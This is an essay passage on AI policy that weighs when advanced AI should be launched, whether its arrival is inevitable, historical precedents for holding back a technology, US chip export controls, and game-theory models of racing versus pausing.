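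The missing probability could matter a great deal. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate in the model from 2.5 to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable launch risk would fall from 19 to about 4 percent. In Bostrom's own calculations for the scenario above, with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause likewise grows from 16 months to more than six years if the death rate drops to that of healthy 20-year-olds, and to almost 15 years if people also care more about the distant future. A firm expectation of such a treatment would make waiting safer even before it existed.

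In a reply to another reader, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but noted that it has been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, people could get part of the benefit that justifies gambling on superintelligence without taking that risk.

### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Some economists defend speed without relying on aging or on the interests of people now alive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the idea that the world is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet advanced enough to be secure. Suppose that the yearly hazard δ (delta) depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative risk X is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, added up over all levels:

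X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the total hazard over all time. Faster progress lowers X because the world spends less time at each level of technology. If crossing a dangerous stretch of technology takes 50 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. Crossing it in 25 years at the same annual hazard reduces the chance to 4.9 percent. Stopping permanently in the middle would be the worst choice, because a constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain.

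A second reason is that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

The argument above is about state risk. Technological development can also be dangerous in itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time needed for the same progress, so this part of the cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on this part, because each invention carries the same risk whenever it comes. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it. In that case, a world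 with both kinds of risk has a safest speed, fast enough to leave the dangerous state but not so fast that the inventions become too dangerous. In the latest version of their paper, they conclude that the safest speed is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

They set out three conditions under which someone who cares only about reducing cumulative risk should prefer faster AI development:

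- AI will soon speed up technology in general, so that slowing AI means slowing everything.
- The danger comes mainly from the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

The second condition is doubtful for AI. If developers introduce several new generations of systems in the time it takes to understand one, doubling the speed of development could easily more than double the yearly hazard. The third condition is even more doubtful. In an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner name extreme policy failure as one of the few cases in which acceleration typically raises the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve may never turn downward if people fail to coordinate. Rival companies and countries may each want more safety but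 not pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to others.

In one of the paper's own examples, safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. With slow technological growth, the cumulative risk is finite, so the world has some chance of surviving forever. With fast growth, technology advances faster than policy can improve, the cumulative risk becomes infinite, and catastrophe is certain. Binder's model makes a similar assumption, since its launch risk falls with the passing years and not with the level of technology. The disagreement is therefore partly about where safety comes from. Faster development adds little risk if safety comes from wealth and from work on more advanced systems, but it adds a lot if safety comes from time to think, test and negotiate.

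The size of the risk still ahead also matters. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that standing still might be better if the world is fairly safe now and would have to pass through a very dangerous period to become safer. Suppose the risk today is 0.01 percent a year and getting through the dangerous period carries a 20 percent risk. A world that stood still would take about 2,200 years to build up the same risk. It would still have to leave that state eventually, but would have a long time to prepare.

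According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the 2020 version of the model the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that it ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. The later version addresses part of this objection by making risk depend on technology, but it still relies on richer societies choosing to restrain dangerous uses.

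Even if all three conditions were met, the conclusion would be narrower than a call to launch AI quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI once it exists, or on whether they should slow particular kinds of AI development. The conclusion also does not carry over easily to resource depletion. A society that grows twice as fast spends fewer years at each level of technology, which shortens its exposure to dangers that build up over time, such as nuclear war. But it may use just as much copper and phosphorus at each level, so faster growth does much less to reduce dangers that depend on how much it consumes.

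## Whether the arrival of AI is fixed

Every calculation of the best time to launch advanced AI assumes that somebody can choose the time. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, largely deny this in *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people decide. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that physical facts and economic incentives, more than deliberate choice, settle which technologies appear.

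Mechanize sells automation, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, so the company's founders have an obvious interest in persuading engineers that refusing such work is pointless. But they accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which leaves the date of AI's arrival open. They doubt only that the world can give up a very advantageous technology entirely.

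### Simultaneous invention

Their first piece of evidence is that separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt aluminum. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton considered repeated discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

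These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. Likewise, if an AI researcher resigns in protest, somebody else will probably do the work, perhaps a little later.

They show much less about expensive projects. Hall did his early experiments in a woodshed, but Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, seven years before one ran, and spent much of that time looking for money. At least two people were able to come up with the idea, but building the engine also required a sponsor. Advanced AI requires sponsors with far more money, since a single large data center costs tens of billions of dollars.

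The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. In his Guardian article, Garrison Lovely argues that the United States built it when it did because of a mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks that without the wartime project it is unclear when, or possibly even if, anyone would have built one. Several other governments had started work on nuclear weapons by 1945, which suggests that someone would have built the bomb eventually. But none was close to finishing, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 relied partly on stolen American designs.

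Lists of inventions are also a biased sample, because they leave out the technologies that nobody developed. Suppose 100 technologies were possible, people developed 60 of them, and 45 of those had more than one independent inventor. A historian would find that three quarters of all inventions had several inventors, and might conclude that invention is almost automatic, even though nobody developed the other 40 technologies.

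Even a great need doesn't always produce a quick result. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Yet Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that although Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The delay between having enough computing power to train an AI model and training it has varied. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. But Lovely had noted in July 2025, before their essay appeared, that enough computing power for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, existed more than a decade before the model was trained. A determinist could answer that GPT-2 also needed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers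 published in 2017. That is a fair answer, but it weakens the general claim that inventions soon follow their prerequisites, because the claim becomes true by definition if the prerequisites include whatever idea or funding happened to be missing.

### Isolated societies

The second piece of evidence is that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues note that both societies had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the number zero, a hereditary nobility and a bureaucracy to collect taxes. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which separate societies then find independently, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

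The most detailed reply comes from Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI company, Workshop Labs. In *Technocalvinism*, he compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals. Drago answers that they could have used wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also mentions a Greek device from the second century BC that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Nobody built machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century.

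These examples show that people can have the parts of a useful technology for centuries without using them. They do not show that the neglect would have lasted forever, since Mexico eventually got carts from Spain. Drago answers that this was diffusion and not a second invention.

We can also learn very little about dates from convergence. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. If isolated societies can reach the same invention millennia apart, we can't use their similarities to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Today, ideas spread quickly between countries. This makes it harder for any one country to hold AI back, but it also means a joint decision by a few could affect nearly everyone.

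### Technologies without substitutes

Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have already rejected some technologies. They accept that the world stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly ended nuclear power. (The second claim is exaggerated. The United States almost stopped building new reactors, but reactors still supply nearly a fifth of its electricity.) Barnett and colleagues reply that a society can easily restrain a technology when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. Without reactors, for example, people can burn coal or gas.

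They argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machines in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

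Drago objects that this claim is narrower than the one the essay starts with, and that no evidence could refute it. If people don't develop a technology, a determinist can always conclude that its advantages were not decisive. The claim is testable only if someone judges the advantages before knowing the outcome.

Nuclear weapons come close to such a test. According to Lovely, many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s feared that every country able to build them would do so. Roughly three dozen programs have existed, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so about three quarters ended without a lasting arsenal. The number of warheads is also less than a fifth of its 1986 peak. Many of the countries that stopped had a partial substitute in an ally's weapons. Still, the essay's best example supports only half of its claim, because treaties and diplomacy did not abolish nuclear weapons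 but did help keep them out of most countries that had considered them.

Some of Lovely's other examples fit the essay's rule because people were choosing between ways to do the same thing. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer when industry could replace them. The Sierra Club's campaign against coal helped close more than a third of US coal plants in five years, but utilities could switch to cheap gas.

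The failed controls were also all on things people can copy easily: books, drawings and software. Ancient China did better with silk, keeping its production methods from spreading west for many centuries despite the fortune outsiders could have made. Slow travel made this much easier than it would be now. Whether controls on AI would work therefore depends partly on how much of AI people can copy and how much they must build.

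### Bostrom's weaker claim

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is easier to defend because it is only about what people will eventually develop if research continues. *The Future of Humanity* leaves the order of inventions open, and allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or not at all. Barnett and colleagues go further and claim that the order is roughly fixed, so evidence for the conjecture supports only part of their position.

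The condition could fail by chance. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the report, a nuclear war might have ended technological development across much of the world. Such a war would show that people are not guaranteed the chance to develop a tempting technology, but it would not show that they can resist one.

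Rivalry between countries is the main reason to expect no ban would last. In a shorter article with the same title, Bostrom observes that when one country stopped growing in the past, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He adds that a single world order would escape this pressure because it would have no outside competitor. Such an order could maintain a ban for a very long time, but it would also have no outsiders to correct its mistakes.

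Without a world order, any ban has some chance of failing each year. By the hazard formula, if that chance is 1 percent, a ban has about a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years, 37 percent of lasting a century, and less than 1 percent of lasting 500 years. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but both sides of the debate can be partly right, because restraint can plausibly last for decades even if it almost certainly can't last forever.

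### Technologies that people left alone

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a promising technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

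Two of his cases concern AI itself. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year program to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades later than they could have, because early funding and hardware favored programs that follow explicit rules. If that is right, funding choices have already changed when advanced AI will arrive, although nobody made them for that purpose.

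Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop but hear little about those that were planned and never built. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Many of the cases may have little to do with restraint, so the opposite mistake is also possible. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. He acknowledges that some governments dropped projects because they looked unworkable, redundant or too expensive. In a comment on another researcher's project, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

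Grace concentrates on clearly valuable technologies that people slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists who feared the risks of combining DNA from different organisms paused some experiments in the 1970s, then resumed under agreed rules. Grace presents the list as guesses about economic value. Most of the entries are delays, so they are good evidence that caution can slow a profitable technology but weak evidence that it can stop one.

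Geoengineering may be the most valuable technology on such lists. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. That figure makes the restraint look more impressive than it is, because the benefit would be spread over the whole world. A country that cooled the planet would receive only part of the benefit and might get all the blame for a drought. The first developer of advanced AI could expect to keep far more of the gain. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also lists nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers among AI Impacts' case studies, but neither offers a quick military advantage.

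### Four cases compared

Human cloning, nuclear power, nuclear weapons and biological weapons differ in ways that help explain how well restraint has worked.

| Technology | Military value | Substitutes | Visibility | Cost | Who broke the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Almost none for decades | Ordinary reproduction | Low; a small laboratory is enough | Low | No confirmed case |
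| Nuclear power | Indirect, through fuel and skills | Coal, gas, water, wind and sun | Very high | Billions of dollars per plant | No worldwide ban; China and others kept building |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Partly, an ally's protection | High for fuel plants and tests | High | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the 1968 treaty; North Korea left it |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain; slow and hard to aim | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Low | Low | The Soviet Union, in secret |

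Cloning is the clearest example of a technology being successfully held back. Barnett and colleagues call it a genuine counterexample, but argue that it proves little because a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. The first reason is strong, but the second matters less than they suggest, because delaying AI by one generation would be very valuable. In the main example from Binder's model, the best time to wait before launching AI was 23 years.

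The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related ban by editing the genes of human embryos, and the first babies were born in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and nobody has openly repeated the experiment. His violation did not end the restraint, because other scientists had little to gain by copying him and a lot to lose.

Biological weapons are the worst precedent for a ban on AI. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly expanded its program and kept it going for about two decades. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The treaty has no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The violation is especially worrying because the weapons had doubtful military value, which suggests that a government may cheat on a ban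 simply because it suspects its rival of cheating.

Nuclear weapons had much greater military value, but restraint on them worked better in one respect because building them takes special materials and large plants. Inspectors and satellites can often find these, which gave other governments time to apply pressure. Ease of detection therefore seems to matter at least as much as the temptation to build, although four cases are too few to prove it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep the weapons they already had, so it is a precedent for limiting who has a powerful technology but a poor one for preventing the technology from existing.

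### AI by the same criteria

Advanced AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to cloning in military value. It could design weapons, break into computer networks and plan military campaigns, and it would also make money. Barnett and colleagues expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind economically. Maas identifies conditions that have helped countries hold back from a technology on their own, including a long development period without profitable products, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He finds these conditions weak or absent for AI, whose developers can sell each new model. Public dislike may now be stronger than when Maas wrote in 2022. Lovely reports that large majorities of Americans reject superhuman AI in the few polls that ask about it.

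Advanced AI has only partial substitutes. Human workers can already do the work it would do, but more slowly and at greater cost. Specialized AI tools could provide many of its benefits in medicine and energy. Neither would satisfy a general who expected an enemy to have advanced AI.

The best prospects for restraining AI development come from how visible and expensive it is. All the leading AI chips depend on two companies, TSMC and ASML. The largest data center can draw about a gigawatt of power, which makes it very hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. Lovely argues that governments could order cloud companies to stop large training runs that break safety rules, in reply to an entrepreneur who said that regulating AI would require control over "every line of written code". Governments could set the threshold so that it affected only developers able to spend more than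 $100 million on one run.

A fixed threshold would not work for long, because better methods make each unit of computing power about three times as effective every year. If a training run costs C today and the threshold is L, the same result will cost less than the threshold after

T = ln(C/L) / ln(3)

years, even if chips never become cheaper. For a $1 billion run and a $100 million threshold, that is about 2.1 years. For a $10 billion run it is 4.2 years. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more and more developers under the rules, or slow the spread of better methods as well. Progress in methods might itself slow if researchers could not test ideas on large systems, so these times are probably too short. But they show why control over chips can buy years more easily than it can buy centuries.

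Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them builds a dangerous system by mistake. Grace argues that if advanced AI would probably destroy its own makers, they have no reason to build it. Countries that understood the danger would then not need a treaty to hold back. But developers disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic one may go first. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. Scarce chips reduce this risk by limiting the number of developers.

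Some of the incentive to race comes from people's beliefs about AI and about their rivals. Fisher and Severini note that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get it first. A government that thinks its rival can't be stopped will hurry, and the rival will treat this as a reason to hurry too. Evidence that the other side is willing to slow down could weaken the pressure, but the military and commercial advantages of getting AI first would remain.

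### The US chip rule of November 2026

A recent US rule, in effect since November 19, offers some evidence about how far a government can change AI's timetable by restricting access to chips. American law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The new rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from evading existing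 restrictions through remote computing.

Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. At 12 months, it would release three models in three years instead of six, and if each brought the same improvement as before, it would end the period 18 months behind its old schedule.

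This forecast concerns a rule that is barely two weeks old, and Moonshot may have an interest in exaggerating the harm. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have also warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. It also reports that China is trying harder to become self-reliant, so the delay could shrink as Chinese chips improve.

Evasion is already widespread. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about one and a half times the capacity of the world's largest AI site. According to documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot itself signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents. The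 controls still have some effect, because they have pushed up the black-market price of a rack of these chips, which *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports has risen to $2.8 million.

Methods and knowledge are harder to control than chips. Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents found that their techniques were becoming more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation helps a company catch up, but it requires a stronger model to copy. It is therefore a serious problem for controls on one country but would be a smaller one for a joint slowdown, because if the leading developers all paused, the companies behind them would soon have less to learn from.

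The rule probably has little effect on when advanced AI first arrives, because American companies lead the field and the rule does not slow them. It might even help them a little by leaving more chips for American customers. It does suggest that a government with control over chips can delay some developers by a year or more, though no government has tried to use that control on every developer at once.

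### Whether, when, in what form and by whom

Advanced AI is likely, but not certain, to arrive if technological civilization lasts for many centuries. Bostrom's conjecture is a reasonable argument for this conditional inevitability. Lovely rejects inevitability but accepts that nobody can rule out people building advanced AI over many millennia. It remains uncertain whether civilization will last and whether a ban could become permanent. A permanent ban would probably require a world order that no country could leave.

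The date AI arrives is not fixed. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible, and the histories of penicillin and neural networks suggest that useful technologies can be delayed by a decade or more by accident. Grace warns against treating a delay as worthless because it can't last forever. How much delay is possible depends on who attempts it. If one company stopped while close rivals continued, it would delay AI by months at most. The United States and China together control most chips and data centers, so they could plausibly delay it by years and perhaps by decades. No precedent shows that they would agree to do this, or that an agreement would hold.

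Economic pressure partly determines what form AI takes. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum with building a robot that cleans rooms on its own. The vacuum still needs a person in every room, while a factory can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. They conclude that systems that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them in the long run. Drago replies that people will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that investment could make such tools competitive, as subsidies did for solar and wind power. That seems possible for a time and in some jobs, but it is unlikely to prevent full automation wherever a machine alone is much cheaper and the law allows it.

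Even then, much about the form AI takes would remain open. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a partial defense of determinism, Keller agrees that technology strongly shapes societies but thinks the route still matters. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. AI could similarly arrive with or without reliable safety methods, and under the control of elected governments or of a few companies. Keller does not want the United States to stop alone, but adds that speeding AI up leaves society less time to prepare.

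**Who builds advanced AI first** is the least fixed of the four. It needs so many chips that only a few companies and governments could be first, and export rules, investment and the choices of scarce experts all affect which of them is. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and that the researcher refused. Companies would not offer so much if it made no difference where one person worked. The common argument that someone less responsible will build AI if a careful company does not is therefore true only if particular rivals have the chips and staff to take that company's place.

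## What to do if it is fixed, and if it is a choice

A single company with close rivals can do little to change when advanced AI arrives, but the United States and China may be able to choose the date if they act together. A person can therefore treat the date as fixed when deciding where to work and as open to change when deciding how to vote.

If the date when advanced AI arrives is fixed, people can still influence who builds it, through export controls, investment and protection against theft. They can make it safer through research and testing. They can also prepare society, for example by repairing vulnerable software and deciding how people will earn a living if machines do most of the work.

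If the date is a choice, all of this remains useful, and people can also pause training, cap AI capabilities, or negotiate treaties. The two strategies conflict mainly over whether to race. Helping a careful company get ahead makes sense if somebody is bound to build AI soon, but if a joint delay is possible, it could ruin that delay because rivals would notice and speed up.

### The cost of each mistake

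| | The date is really fixed | A joint delay is really possible |
|---|---|---|
| **People treat the date as fixed** | No mistake. Effort goes to safety, security and preparation. | They race when they could have waited, and launch AI at a higher risk than necessary. |
| **People treat the date as a choice** | They spend political effort on a delay that fails, and careful developers may lose ground to careless ones. | No mistake, provided they use the extra time well. |

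The two mistakes probably don't cost the same. In the main example from Binder's model, waiting ten years raised the chance that everything goes well from 90 to 95.4 percent. People who wrongly gave up on such a delay would lose those 5.4 percentage points. Suppose a failed attempt costs 1 point because it weakens careful developers, and let x be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Trying is worthwhile when

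5.4x > 1 − x

which is true for any x above about 16 percent. If failure cost 5.4 points too, x would have to be above 50 percent. Nobody has measured the cost of failure, so a person who thinks a treaty is unlikely could reasonably support an attempt or oppose it. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die of old age during the wait, which matters a great deal to anyone who counts only people now alive.

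### When belief in inevitability fulfills itself

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A builds** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B builds. On average, A can expect

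- from holding back: 4(1 − p) + 0·p = 4 − 4p
- from building: 3(1 − p) + 1·p = 3 − 2p

Holding back is better if p is below one half, and the same is true for B. If each developer puts the chance that the other will build at 40 percent, both hold back and get 4. If each puts it at 60 percent, both build and get 1. The technology and the payoffs are the same in both cases. Developers who built could later point to each other as proof that AI was inevitable, although they built only because each thought the other probably would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

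Now suppose that building alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Building then gives 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p, which is always one more than holding back gives. Both developers therefore build, whatever they believe the other will do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't solve it, because even a developer certain that the other would hold back would do better by building.

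If building alone has a payoff b below 4, a developer should hold back when p is below (4 − b)/(5 − b). This limit is one third when b is 3.5 and two thirds when b is 2. The more a developer expects to gain from being the only one with AI, the more it has to trust its rival before holding back makes sense.

In the real world, convincing evidence that advanced AI would endanger its own makers would lower b. An agreement to share the profits and medical benefits would also lower it, because being first would matter less. A decisive military advantage for the winner would raise it.

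Inspection can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose both developers agree to hold back, and inspectors have a chance q of catching a cheat early enough for the other developer to start building too. The cheat gets 5 if undetected and 1 if caught, an average of 5 − 4q, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once q exceeds one quarter. If q is one half, cheating yields 3 on average, and a developer should hold back as long as p is below two thirds. Inspection can therefore work even if it misses some cheats, provided it catches enough of them early. This gets harder each year as better methods let a cheat reach the same result with fewer chips.

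Trust is also harder to maintain among many developers. Suppose there are five, with the original payoffs, and a single builder would spoil the outcome for those who hold back. Each should hold back only if there is a better than even chance that all four others will too. If they decide independently, each of the four has to be about 84 percent likely to hold back.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

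People who work on advanced AI often say that someone else would build it if they stopped. Whether this is a good excuse depends on how much later AI would arrive without them and how safe the replacement would be.

One company's exit would delay advanced AI only briefly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Advanced AI might arrive three months later if the leader quit, and might not be delayed at all if a company further back did.

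To include safety, let r₁ be the launch risk if this company builds AI first, r₂ the risk if its nearest rival does, and L the delay in years. If safety research reduces risk at a rate λ, the company's exit changes the launch risk from r₁ to

r₂ · e^(−λL)

With λ at 0.1 and a three-month delay, a company's exit lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.75 percent if the rival is equally careful, but raises it to 11.7 percent if the rival's risk is 12 percent. The excuse is sound for a company that is really more careful than the rival that would replace it. Most companies probably believe they are more careful than their rivals, and some of them must be wrong.

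The formula leaves out how a company affects its rivals by staying. Its products push them to hurry, and they can learn from its methods. A public exit might persuade others to hold back, which in a stag hunt could matter far more than the three months. But if the company's staff and chips went straight to a competitor, even the three months might disappear.

The excuse fails as an argument about what all developers should do together. Each of five companies could truthfully claim that quitting alone would delay AI by at most three months. But if every developer near the front stopped for two years, AI would arrive roughly two years later. If only the American companies stopped, Chinese developers would catch up within 6 to 12 months, so the excuse is harder to dismiss for one country than for the world.

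### Who gains from talk of inevitability

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of inevitability serves the companies that use it. The promise that AGI is close helps them raise money for data centers. Opposing any one company also looks pointless if another is bound to build AGI in its place. Governments get "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. The institute adds that US administrations of both parties have actively helped American companies try to win the AI race.

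It also objects to how such talk affects who counts as an expert. Nurses know how AI affects patient care, and parents have opinions about facial recognition in schools, but officials can treat them as bystanders if a great transformation is coming regardless. In the institute's view, warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect as promises of abundance, because both make AI look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

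Some of the institute's evidence is less convincing now. It cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but AI has since advanced much faster than most researchers expected. The criticism of warnings also looks weaker after 2026, when fear of catastrophe led some developers to propose limits on their own work. The point about who profits, however, doesn't depend on the survey or on that criticism.

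In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) likewise advises people to notice who calls AI inevitable and why. The article's example of a reversal is the smartphone, which seemed a fact of life until evidence of harm to teenagers led many US school districts to ban phones. The bans are a good example of people restricting a technology after nearly everyone has adopted it, but they give little evidence about whether people can prevent a technology from being developed, since they did not stop anyone from making phones.

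Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that critics of AI can be as fatalistic as its promoters, and that both narrow the range of policies governments consider. They compare people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and scholars who study present harms. Their evidence is thin, because they analyze only one text from each group. Two of those texts aren't fatalistic even as they describe them, since one calls on governments to halt or strictly regulate AI and the other holds that communities can refuse harmful technology. They also cite a more useful study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises create a lock-in, because people who have already invested expect a return. In the two-developer example, the lock-in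 would raise the payoff from building.

If an executive would call AI inevitable whether or not it was, hearing them say so should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate that it is. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of inventions or the supply of chips. The same caution applies to executives who ask for limits, since strict rules can burden a new competitor more than an established company. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests.

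### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits:

- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people are less willing to pause later.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork without reducing the danger.
- Development continues in secret or in less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security moves the work to the military.
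- Governments ignore the campaign, no catastrophe follows, and the people who warned of one lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies the race.
- Countries cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict after accusing each other of cheating.
- The pause causes a recession, and people fight over what they see as a shrinking pool of resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI, and to other dangers that advanced AI could have reduced.
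- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian.
- Chips and methods keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, and debate becomes too polarized for careful policy.
- AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures and stresses that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. Several are unlikely to happen together. A weakly enforced pause might drive development abroad, but it would hardly produce a totalitarian world government. Stricter enforcement would reduce cheating but increase the risk of tyranny or a permanent ban.

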